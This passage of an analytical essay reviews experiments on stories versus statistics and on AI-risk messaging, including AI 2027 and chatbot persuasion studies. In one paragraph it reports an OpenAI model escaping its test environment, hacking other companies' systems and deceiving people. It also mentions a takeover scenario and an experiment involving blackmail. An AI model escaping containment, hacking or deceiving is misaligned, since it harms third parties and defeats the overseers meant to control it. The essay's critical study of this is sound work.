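In the product experiment, people who forgot the evidence mostly returned to their original opinions. But memory and persuasion don't always go together. A reader can remember a story in detail without believing it. She can also forget a story but keep the opinion it gave her, which may be why some vivid messages in the drunk-driving experiment had an effect only after two days. And a message can still influence her even when she remembers that it is worthless.

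In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) studied the last of these. Their 1,500 participants estimated what share of analysts had a good opinion of each of four invented companies, again starting from 50 percent. For each company they saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a paragraph of praise or criticism. The verdict had an even chance of being about a different company. Participants gave an estimate, learned whether the verdict was about the right company, and then gave a second estimate.

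Once people know that a verdict is about another company, their answers should return to 50 percent. On average, they ended up 1.3 points away after a verdict alone and 4.2 points away after a verdict with a paragraph. The 4.2-point error is small compared with the 18 points by which a story moved people in the product experiment.

The result persisted when Musolff and colleagues made the retraction harder to miss. The extra effect of the paragraph was 2.2 points when the retraction was on the same screen as the question, and 4.4 when people had to confirm that they had read it. It was 3.1 points even when people learned, before seeing the verdict, that the verdict was irrelevant. Videos in which an animated analyst spoke the text had a somewhat larger extra effect than the written text (3.5 points compared with 2.4), but the difference could be due to chance.

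Musolff and colleagues suggest that the paragraph changes people's starting point by making them imagine a company like the one it describes. For example, praise might move a reader's starting point from 50 to 54, and the verdict might then raise her estimate to 65. When she learns that the verdict doesn't apply, she subtracts the 11 points it added and returns to 54, because she doesn't notice the first change or can't undo it.

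Two other measures fit this account. People said they could picture the company more vividly after a retracted paragraph than after a bare verdict (3.7 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). When they described the company aloud, their tone of voice also followed the retracted verdict about twice as strongly after a paragraph.

Most of the remaining influence came from people who admitted that the paragraph had affected them. Among those who denied it, the extra effect was about 0.9 points, with weak evidence that it was above zero (p = .096). These results suggest that people can notice a story's influence and still fail to correct for it. They are weaker evidence that stories also influence people without their knowledge.

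The researchers then replaced the praise and criticism with neutral details, such as the company's industry and how it charges its clients. The neutral paragraph added only 0.87 points, with an interval from −0.67 to 2.41, so it had no detectable effect. However, the interval includes the 2.4 points for evaluative text, so the experiment doesn't establish that neutral text has no effect, or even a smaller one. Neutral stories in the product experiment were still much easier to remember than statistics, so if the difference between neutral and evaluative text is real, what makes a story memorable isn't quite the same as what makes it hard to discount.

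The researchers also used "story" and "statistic" in unusual senses. The "statistic" was one analyst's opinion. Their example of a "story" praises a company's leaders for their discipline and long-term thinking but describes no events, so it is closer to an argument. The experiment may therefore show that reasons still influence people after a retraction. A story with characters and events could have a larger or smaller lasting effect.

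Everyone also answered within minutes, so these results show that a retraction doesn't immediately remove all of a message's influence. They don't show whether the remaining influence lasts until the next day. In *Why we prefer stories to statistics* (2026), a news release from the researchers' institute, ECONtribute, Zimmermann argues that fact-checking isn't enough and that emotional stories based on the facts could help. None of these experiments tested such a story, and Lee and Albarracín found the existing evidence on corrective stories inconclusive.

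## Experiments on AI risk messages

Researchers and campaigners have run about a dozen tests of messages about AI risk, but nobody seems to have compared a story with an argument that makes the same points. Most of the tests compare a warning with no warning, or one danger with another, so they are better evidence on whether a warning can change people's views of AI than on what form it should take.

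### Early tests of essays and news items

In 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander assigned about 3,000 of his readers one of five essays, based on the last digit of their birth date. Four explained why advanced AI might be dangerous. The fifth, on whether we live in a simulation, was the control. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. People who read an AI essay were significantly more concerned afterward than people who read the control essay, but the four AI essays did not differ significantly in their effect.

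Alexander also asked about individual steps in the case for worrying. For example, the average rating of how likely a superintelligent AI is to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8. The essays emphasised different steps, but there was little sign that any essay was more persuasive on the steps it emphasised. Alexander suggests that people who became more worried in general may have raised all their answers.

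About two thirds of the effect remained a month later. In the product-review experiment, the effect of statistics faded much more after only one day. This difference fits the idea that a page of reasons persuades for longer than a number alone. But only 2,347 of the 3,627 original participants answered the second survey, and one commenter suspected that people who disliked the subject had dropped out. Dropout can't explain the original half-point effect, which Alexander measured on the day of reading. It would distort the comparison a month later only if the AI essays drove away more sceptics than the control essay did.

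Another commenter raised the harder objection that participants could guess the purpose of an essay on AI risk, and that fans of the blog may have wanted to please its author. Alexander had skipped the first questionnaire for half the sample, so those people had no earlier answer to raise, and both halves changed in the same way. But participants could still have answered to please him without having seen the question before.

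The next tests used real journalism. In December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis of the advocacy group Existential Risk Observatory showed news articles and videos to 500 Americans and Dutch people, 50 per item. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports that participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The group tested seven more items on 350 Americans in April 2023. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the item.

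Neither survey had a control group. People answered the same questions minutes apart, with a warning in between, so some may have raised their answers because they guessed the survey's purpose. The ranking of the items is also unreliable, with only 50 people per item. The group suggests that trusted outlets were more effective, but the largest increase in the extinction estimate (11 points) and one of the smallest (about 4) both came from articles in *Time*.

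These surveys are also old for this subject. Before reading anything, 6.9 percent of participants in the first survey named AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Four months later, after a surge in news coverage of ChatGPT, 12.3 percent of the new participants did.

### Short arguments and counterarguments

AI Impacts, the group behind the survey with the 5 percent median, tested ten short arguments for AI risk on Americans. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the four polls, which included about 570 people in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI will cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one argument, and then estimated it again.

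In the first poll, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. Afterwards 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them, although many of those who lowered theirs called the argument fairly compelling. The researchers removed the counterarguments for the main poll of 500 people, in which 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

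Even the direction of that change is uncertain. About 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time if both directions were equally likely. Some of the movement was probably noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, perhaps because they couldn't reproduce their first answer.

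The researchers also included an eleventh argument as a control, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates of the danger, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. As in Collins and colleagues' experiments on vividness, people's opinion of a message poorly predicted its effect on them.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. Only about 16 people per argument changed their estimates, so this could be chance, but one reader offered a plausible explanation. The argument included 5 percent as an example of what experts believe, while the respondents' own estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11. Someone who starts at 24 percent and learns that experts say 5 has a reason to worry less. Citing the survey figure as a warning could have the same effect.

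### One victim or many

Another early test addresses stories and statistics most directly. Tabi Ward led it as her honours thesis, with Michael Noetel and colleagues, and *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* summarises the results. The researchers used ChatGPT to draft short texts about harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons, then edited them to keep length and tone consistent. For each harm, one version was about an individual victim and another used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

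The 1,794 participants, from the US, the UK and Australia, each read one text and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. Concern rose after both kinds of text, but it rose 0.06 points more on the concern scale after those about a single victim (p = .016). With this many people, that p-value corresponds to a d of about 0.11, or somewhat less if the analysis adjusted for initial concern. If one reader of each kind of text were picked at random, the reader of the single-victim text would be the more concerned of the two in roughly 53% of such pairs.

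That is close to Lee and Feeley's average for the identifiable victim effect, which fell to nearly zero after adjustment for publication bias. Publication bias could also have inflated Ward and colleagues' result, so it needs a replication.

The researchers attribute the difference to vividness, because participants rated the single-victim texts as more vivid. A figure caption in one posted version of the summary states that the texts with statistics were more vivid, but this is probably a mistake. In the statistical analysis, the texts with statistics had the higher code, and the indirect effect through vividness was negative (−0.04). If those texts had been more vivid, a negative effect would mean that vividness made people less concerned, which would contradict the researchers' explanation. The caption also codes the two versions differently from the analysis, so someone may have swapped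 the labels.

Ward and colleagues go too far in concluding that vividness fully explains the effect of a single victim. After accounting for vividness, the remaining effect was −0.02 with a standard error of 0.03, so a further effect as large as the original 0.06 is still possible. They also measured vividness rather than assigning it, and people may describe a text as vivid because it worried them.

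*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* also recommends vivid stories to people who warn about existential risk, but most of the harms tested had already happened to someone. One story was instead about an invented future victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the most compelling. A commenter doubted that the advice applies to existential risk, because making a takeover scenario specific seems to backfire. The nerve agent story is slight evidence against that worry, though a poison attack is much easier to picture than a loss of control over AI.

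### Extinction against other dangers

Since 2025, researchers have published larger experiments, several of which compare messages about different AI dangers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper style so that the groups' headlines would differ only in subject.

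The table shows how existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with no headlines. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below .01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | .01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | .25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below .01 |
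| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | .22 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it occurs | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | .051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | .67 |

Reading a few headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only result that supports the complaint, the fall of 0.42, did not reappear in the third experiment. People remained more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

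Hoes and Gilardi use "narrative" in their title to mean an interpretation of what is dangerous about AI, not a story with characters and events. Their experiments show that headlines about extinction have some effect, but can't show whether a story about extinction would have a larger one.

A message test by a campaign group was much more discouraging about extinction as a theme. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each of 15 questions showed four messages, and people chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk came last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

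This method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 11. If most people can tell which they slightly prefer, the ranking will look decisive. The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and AI Impacts' music argument is a reason to distrust such judgments.

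Trippenbach and colleagues add that plain statements of risk worked better than vivid storytelling for the themes of jobs and children. Their clearest example is from a different theme, mental health, where one storytelling line did so badly that it lowered the theme's average. The speaker in that line says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. But readers have no time to become absorbed in a single sentence, so its failure is weak evidence about stories of several pages.

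### Making the danger feel close

If warnings about extinction work poorly because it feels remote, a nearer date might help. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this idea for job losses with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group read no forecast. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the forecasts hardly changed people's views on when jobs would disappear or their support for policies such as retraining and a basic income.

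The university's article contradicts itself about worry. It first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later says that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggested that 2060 seemed more credible than an imminent disruption, which fits only the later statement. Either way, the effects were small, which counts against the idea that a writer can mobilise readers just by giving an earlier date. The forecasts were also about work, and readers may react differently to a date for human extinction.

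A story could also make a danger feel closer by means other than its date. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments on other distant risks, one about science funding and the other about satellite cybersecurity. Participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own life under a future policy. Compared with reading an expert's short text on the same subject, this made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Much of that difference could come from the work of writing, since the readers wrote nothing.

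Feeling close to a risk may not lead to support for action. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes an experiment in which parents read either a factual report on climate change or a letter from someone living in the future. One version of the letter was personalised and came from their own child. Neither version produced significantly more support for climate policies or willingness to donate than the report did. AI campaigners need this kind of comparison between a story and facts about a large, mostly future danger, but nobody seems to have run one about AI.

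### A talk with objections and replies

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

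About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer. The table breaks down the changes by how much people had already heard about the subject (it leaves out the one person who had heard nothing).

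| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Everyone had started with similar estimates, so starting too near the top of the scale doesn't explain why experienced people changed less. In Alexander's experiment, by contrast, people with little familiarity gained 0.8 points, compared with an average of 0.5, which he did not consider a clear difference. The fall among experts is based on only two people.

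The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the true average change was smaller. Kestin and Soares, one of whom gave the talk, also acknowledge that people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll.

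Still, the result contrasts with AI Impacts' first poll, where counterarguments seemed to turn a small increase into a decrease. Kestin raised counterarguments at length, and estimates rose anyway. One difference is that Soares could reply to them, whereas people in the poll saw a list of objections with no answers. A reader of AI Impacts' results had proposed testing the effect of replies by adding a response to each counterargument. The two studies differ in almost everything else, so comparing them only suggests that this test is worth running.

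### Company leaders' warnings and a real incident

In summer 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to show their reactions as they listened. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), describes the July script, which argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

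Before the August groups, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its isolated test environment, hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the leaders' warnings with a simple account of this incident and reports a sizable persuasive effect. People who might have dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering now found them plausible. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

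The weak result for the leaders' warnings agrees with AI Impacts' finding that expert opinion was the least effective argument. But Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or how large the effect was, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped.

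The incident is evidence as well as a story. Someone who doubts that an AI system could escape its developers' control learns that one has got out of a test environment. A warning from Altman doesn't establish that, though one incident can't show how often this happens. A dry sentence reporting the escape might have worked as well as the full account. To find out, Engagious would have had to give some groups the sentence and others the account.

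Policy support may not have required greater worry either. In July, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The incident made the danger more plausible, but Engagious doesn't report that it increased support for those policies.

Internet search data also weakly suggest that real cases attract attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the AI safety summit that followed, then rose in August 2025 amid news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots. They treat these data as illustrative, since a burst of searches can follow any large news story and may not last.

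### A scenario against an argument

Only one of these studies randomly assigned people to something like a takeover scenario or an argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Each read one of four texts:

- an excerpt in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell sets out the main reasons for concern
- an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
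- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk

The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, including one that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly (35 percent agreed beforehand). Comparing Russell's readers with Aschenbrenner's therefore comes close to testing the effect of the scenario form. But with about 28 experts per text, any difference between two groups is uncertain by about half a standard deviation either way, which is larger than almost every effect of story form in the wider research. The two texts also have different authors and make different claims, so if one changed more minds, we couldn't tell whether the scenario form was responsible.

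The experiment with the best control over content tested wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited the same articles into two versions, one of which described AI systems in human terms. For example, one version said nobody fully understands how language models "think", while the other said nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. People read several pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Before and after reading, they answered questions such as whether humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI.

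Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues' Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect or a small one. A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views shifted substantially after a single reading session. So in this experiment, the content of the articles mattered much more than whether the wording made AI sound human.

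Story form may still matter, because describing a model as something that thinks makes it slightly more like a character but doesn't create a plot. Hou and colleagues also chose neutral explanatory articles for this comparison, so that people wouldn't all react to an alarming message. Human terms might have more effect in a warning, where a program that "wants" to stay switched on could seem more threatening than one whose training makes shutdown less likely.

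## Whether the findings apply to a choice between an AI risk story and an argument

A campaigner who has heard about this research might reason, "Stories move people to act, so we should tell stories about AI risk." Even if stories did move people to get vaccinated, her conclusion would need six more premises:

1. A story about an AI takeover is like the stories that researchers tested.
2. An argument about AI risk is like the statistics that they compared with stories.
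3. Researchers measured the outcome that she wants.
4. A story and an argument would reach the same number of people.
5. The form of a message makes enough difference to matter.
6. Moving people's opinions is the right aim.

All six are doubtful.

### Takeover scenarios and patients' stories

Most of the tested stories described something that had happened to someone, or easily could have, such as a patient catching hepatitis B or a restaurant serving stale fish. Readers can compare these events with their own lives, which they can't do with an AI takeover.

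*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a well-known takeover scenario. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its research until the systems surpass humans at every task. China steals one of the models. An employee leaks signs that the AI is working against its developers, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one of the two endings, the race continues and the AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030.

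*AI 2027* is a narrative, but its main characters are companies, governments and AI models, so readers have hardly anyone to identify with. It is also partly a statistical message, because it gives figures for the revenue, electricity use and computing costs of OpenBrain, a fictional company. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* suggests that people can read the scenario either as a forecast or as speculative fiction.

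A scenario also has a plausibility problem that a patient's story doesn't. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario, co-author Eli Lifland puts the chance that AI would have the specific goals it describes at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Every added detail lowers the chance that the whole scenario comes true. If ten independent details are each 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

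Lifland imagines a 3 percent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. Over five years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84 percent. A realistic scenario therefore can't leave out every event that looks far-fetched, although Lifland notes that critics can use such events against it.

It isn't clear whether details make a scenario less persuasive. They could help, because people often rate a detailed scenario as more likely than a vaguer claim it implies, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The one experiment that randomly assigned experts either a takeover scenario or an argument was too small to settle the question.

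### Arguments and statistics

There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a base rate. The available figures are opinions, such as the 5 percent from the AI Impacts survey, so a campaigner's alternative to a story is usually an argument rather than a statistic.

A chain of reasoning may also stay persuasive for longer than a statistic alone. Someone who remembers that a program can't finish its task once it's switched off can reconstruct much of the argument that AI might resist shutdown.

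*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) offers a closer comparison. Its three experiments included 76,977 British adults, most of whom chatted with a language model that tried to change their opinion on one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. One was to tell stories and share personal experiences, another was to present facts and evidence, and the most basic was to be as persuasive as possible.

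The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. No other instruction beat the basic one by more than 1.37 points, so storytelling moved opinions at least 0.9 points less than facts did. Instructions that led the models to make more checkable claims also tended to persuade better, by about 0.3 points per additional claim.

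But the facts were less reliable. The table shows the share of claims that the researchers' automated fact-checker rated as accurate.

| Model | Told to use facts | Other instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The last column combines seven instructions, so it doesn't show how accurate the storytelling conversations were. The false claims may also have been a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

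These experiments are good evidence that storytelling doesn't generally beat a factual case on policy questions, but weaker evidence about AI takeover stories. A chatbot has no personal experiences to share, and participants knew they might be talking to one. Short chat messages also leave little room for transportation (absorption in a story). And an argument about an unprecedented danger depends more on reasoning than on a supply of facts.

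A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), included human persuaders, who do have experiences to share. In 71 percent of their conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and the comparison doesn't separate stories from the other two methods.

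### Concern, probability estimates and careers

The campaigner might want a voter to worry more, an official to raise his estimate of the risk, or a researcher to change careers. Most tests of AI messages measured something close to worry. Stories have no clear advantage over statistics in changing numerical beliefs, such as the official's estimate. No experiment has measured anything like a career change, which takes months to arrange and affects income for years.

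A story can also lead an official to the wrong conclusion, because it doesn't have to state its lesson. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. An official who reads about China stealing OpenBrain's model could decide that the danger is China and that American companies should move faster, even though racing ahead leads to disaster in the scenario.

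*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and behaviour. Language models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to support and sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. In the second of two experiments, facts about the issue were among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Facts raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points compared with an unrelated conversation, while a combination of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

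Facts weren't the best way to get people to act, which gives the campaigner some support, but none of the eight strategies was storytelling. The closest one used vivid imagery and appeals to empathy and outrage, and it beat facts by at most 4.4 points. The best single strategy helped people plan when and how they would act, which a writer can do as easily after an argument as after a story.

The researchers also found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing (r = .18). With only eight strategies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.6 to .8, so the two may still be related. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. The campaigner may therefore need one message to win people over and another to get her supporters to act.

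The effects may also fade before she needs them. In the study with human persuaders, AI conversations moved opinions by 12.9 points at first, but by only 1.9 points when researchers asked again five to ten months later.

### Who chooses to read or watch

Outside the laboratory, most people never see a given message. In the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025), Ben Tappin argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but is rarely that much more persuasive.

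The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that the group paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million.

Suppose the creator's video gives an argument that raises concern by 0.10 standard deviations per viewer, and ControlAI's own channel tells a story that is three times as persuasive. Multiplying the number of viewers by the effect per viewer gives 160,000 for the argument and 2,400 for the story. To match the argument, the story would have to raise each viewer's concern by 20 standard deviations, which is impossible.

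That example compares two channels, not two forms of message. If more people choose to read stories, unequal exposure would be a good reason to tell them. For example, suppose 5 percent of the people who see a link to a story open it, and 2 percent open a link to an argument. The story changes its readers' views by 0.20 and the argument by 0.25. Averaged over everyone who saw the link, the effects are

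story: 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010

argument: 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005

The story does twice as much in total, although it is less persuasive to the people who read it.

There is only anecdotal evidence that AI risk stories attract more people than arguments do. Lifland thinks people find it more compelling to read a scenario to the end than an abstract argument, and says the response to *AI 2027* was well above what he had expected. But lead author Daniel Kokotajlo already had a reputation for good predictions, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had recently switched to narrative videos, including some about AI takeover. But his own best example of winning an audience involved a new title rather than a change from argument to story. His video about an Anthropic experiment flopped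 until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and then it got 10 million views.

A researcher could show people one of the two links at random and later survey everyone, including those who didn't click. But she would need over 600,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.005. Counting clicks online, measuring persuasion in a separate experiment, and multiplying the results would be more practical. The answer would be only approximate, because people who choose to read a story may react differently from people who are paid to read it.

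### How much the form matters

The largest meta-analysis comparing stories with statistics found an average difference of r = .016, or a d of about 0.03. Oschatz and Marker's comparison of stories with non-narrative messages, mostly about health, found a d of about 0.15. The table shows what each difference would mean if people's views followed a bell curve and everyone above a certain point supported a policy.

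| | r = .016 | d = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a random reader of the better message is more favourable than a random reader of the other | 50.9% | 54.2% |
| Extra supporters per 1,000 readers, if 500 would support the policy after the other message | 13 | 60 |
| Extra supporters per 1,000 readers, if 100 would support it after the other message | 6 | 29 |
| People per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 15,300 | 700 |

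Gaining 60 extra supporters per 1,000 readers would be worth some effort, but gaining 13 would be worthwhile only if the better message cost no more to produce. A campaign group could never afford a survey that would confirm the smaller gain.

In the study with human persuaders, elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7. If opinions on that scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points, the gap of 3.6 points is a d of about 0.14. So if the form of a message had an effect of d = 0.15, it would matter about as much as having an elite debater deliver the message instead of an ordinary member of the public. An effect of r = .016 would move opinions by less than one point.

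A message's content may matter more than whether it is a story or an argument. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments in which Argyle and colleagues kept the claims the same and varied how a language model presented them to nearly 3,700 Americans. A single generic paragraph worked as well as a personalised message, a debate or a motivational interview. Each moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. None of the presentations was a story, but the result fits the finding that the number of claims predicts how persuasive an AI conversation is.

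### Persuasion and accuracy

Respondents to AI Impacts' poll put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 24 percent on average before they read anything. If the campaigner trusts the survey of researchers, whose median was 5 percent, a message that raises the public's estimate makes it less accurate by her own standard. She may have good reasons to think the researchers are too optimistic, but then the public needs to hear them, and a frightening story might raise people's estimates without giving any reasons.

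Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, makes a related objection to fiction. When he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots, and some defended the comparison. Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, define the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for a work of fiction.

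Such stories are misleading because of how their events are selected. A screenwriter chooses killer robots because they look good on screen, so the choice is not evidence about AI. Similarly, Dan Whitlock's scheduling program escapes because the plot depends on it. Readers may still conclude that escapes are likely, since labelling a story as fiction made little difference in Green and Brock's experiments. A later correction may not fully undo the effect.

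*AI 2027* has a reply to this kind of objection. It states that its goal was predictive accuracy and that it was not recommending anything. It aimed to be concrete because claims about the future are often too vague to dispute. "AI could speed up research" is hard to refute, but the scenario's claim that OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50 percent faster in early 2026 could turn out to be false. Readers can also reject a particular step, such as the claim that a few months' delay would be enough to make the AI safe. *AI 2027* offered prizes for rival scenarios, in the hope that people could later check who had been right.

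Writing the scenario also showed its authors a problem. Lifland describes trying to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but they couldn't come up with one that seemed realistic.

Public scrutiny has been more limited. Lifland told AXRP that two critics, Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, found faults in the team's quantitative model of when advanced AI would arrive, and the team changed it. But there were fewer good rival scenarios than he had hoped. The model was published alongside the story, so the critics were mainly correcting an argument, though the story may have helped by drawing their attention to the model.

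A single scenario is also bad at conveying uncertainty. Many readers focused on the year 2027, and the authors later added a note that they didn't know exactly when human-level AI would arrive. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that with unlimited time they would have described a range of futures.

So the reply reasonably defends a scenario whose authors are trying to predict what will happen and invite people to disagree. It doesn't defend a campaigner who drafts five scenarios and publishes the one that frightened test readers most, because she chose it for its effect on an audience, as a screenwriter does. Switching to an argument wouldn't remove the problem if she chose her facts the same way. Participants in the 2026 study with human persuaders were bad at noticing when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely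 correlated (r = .05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied to them.
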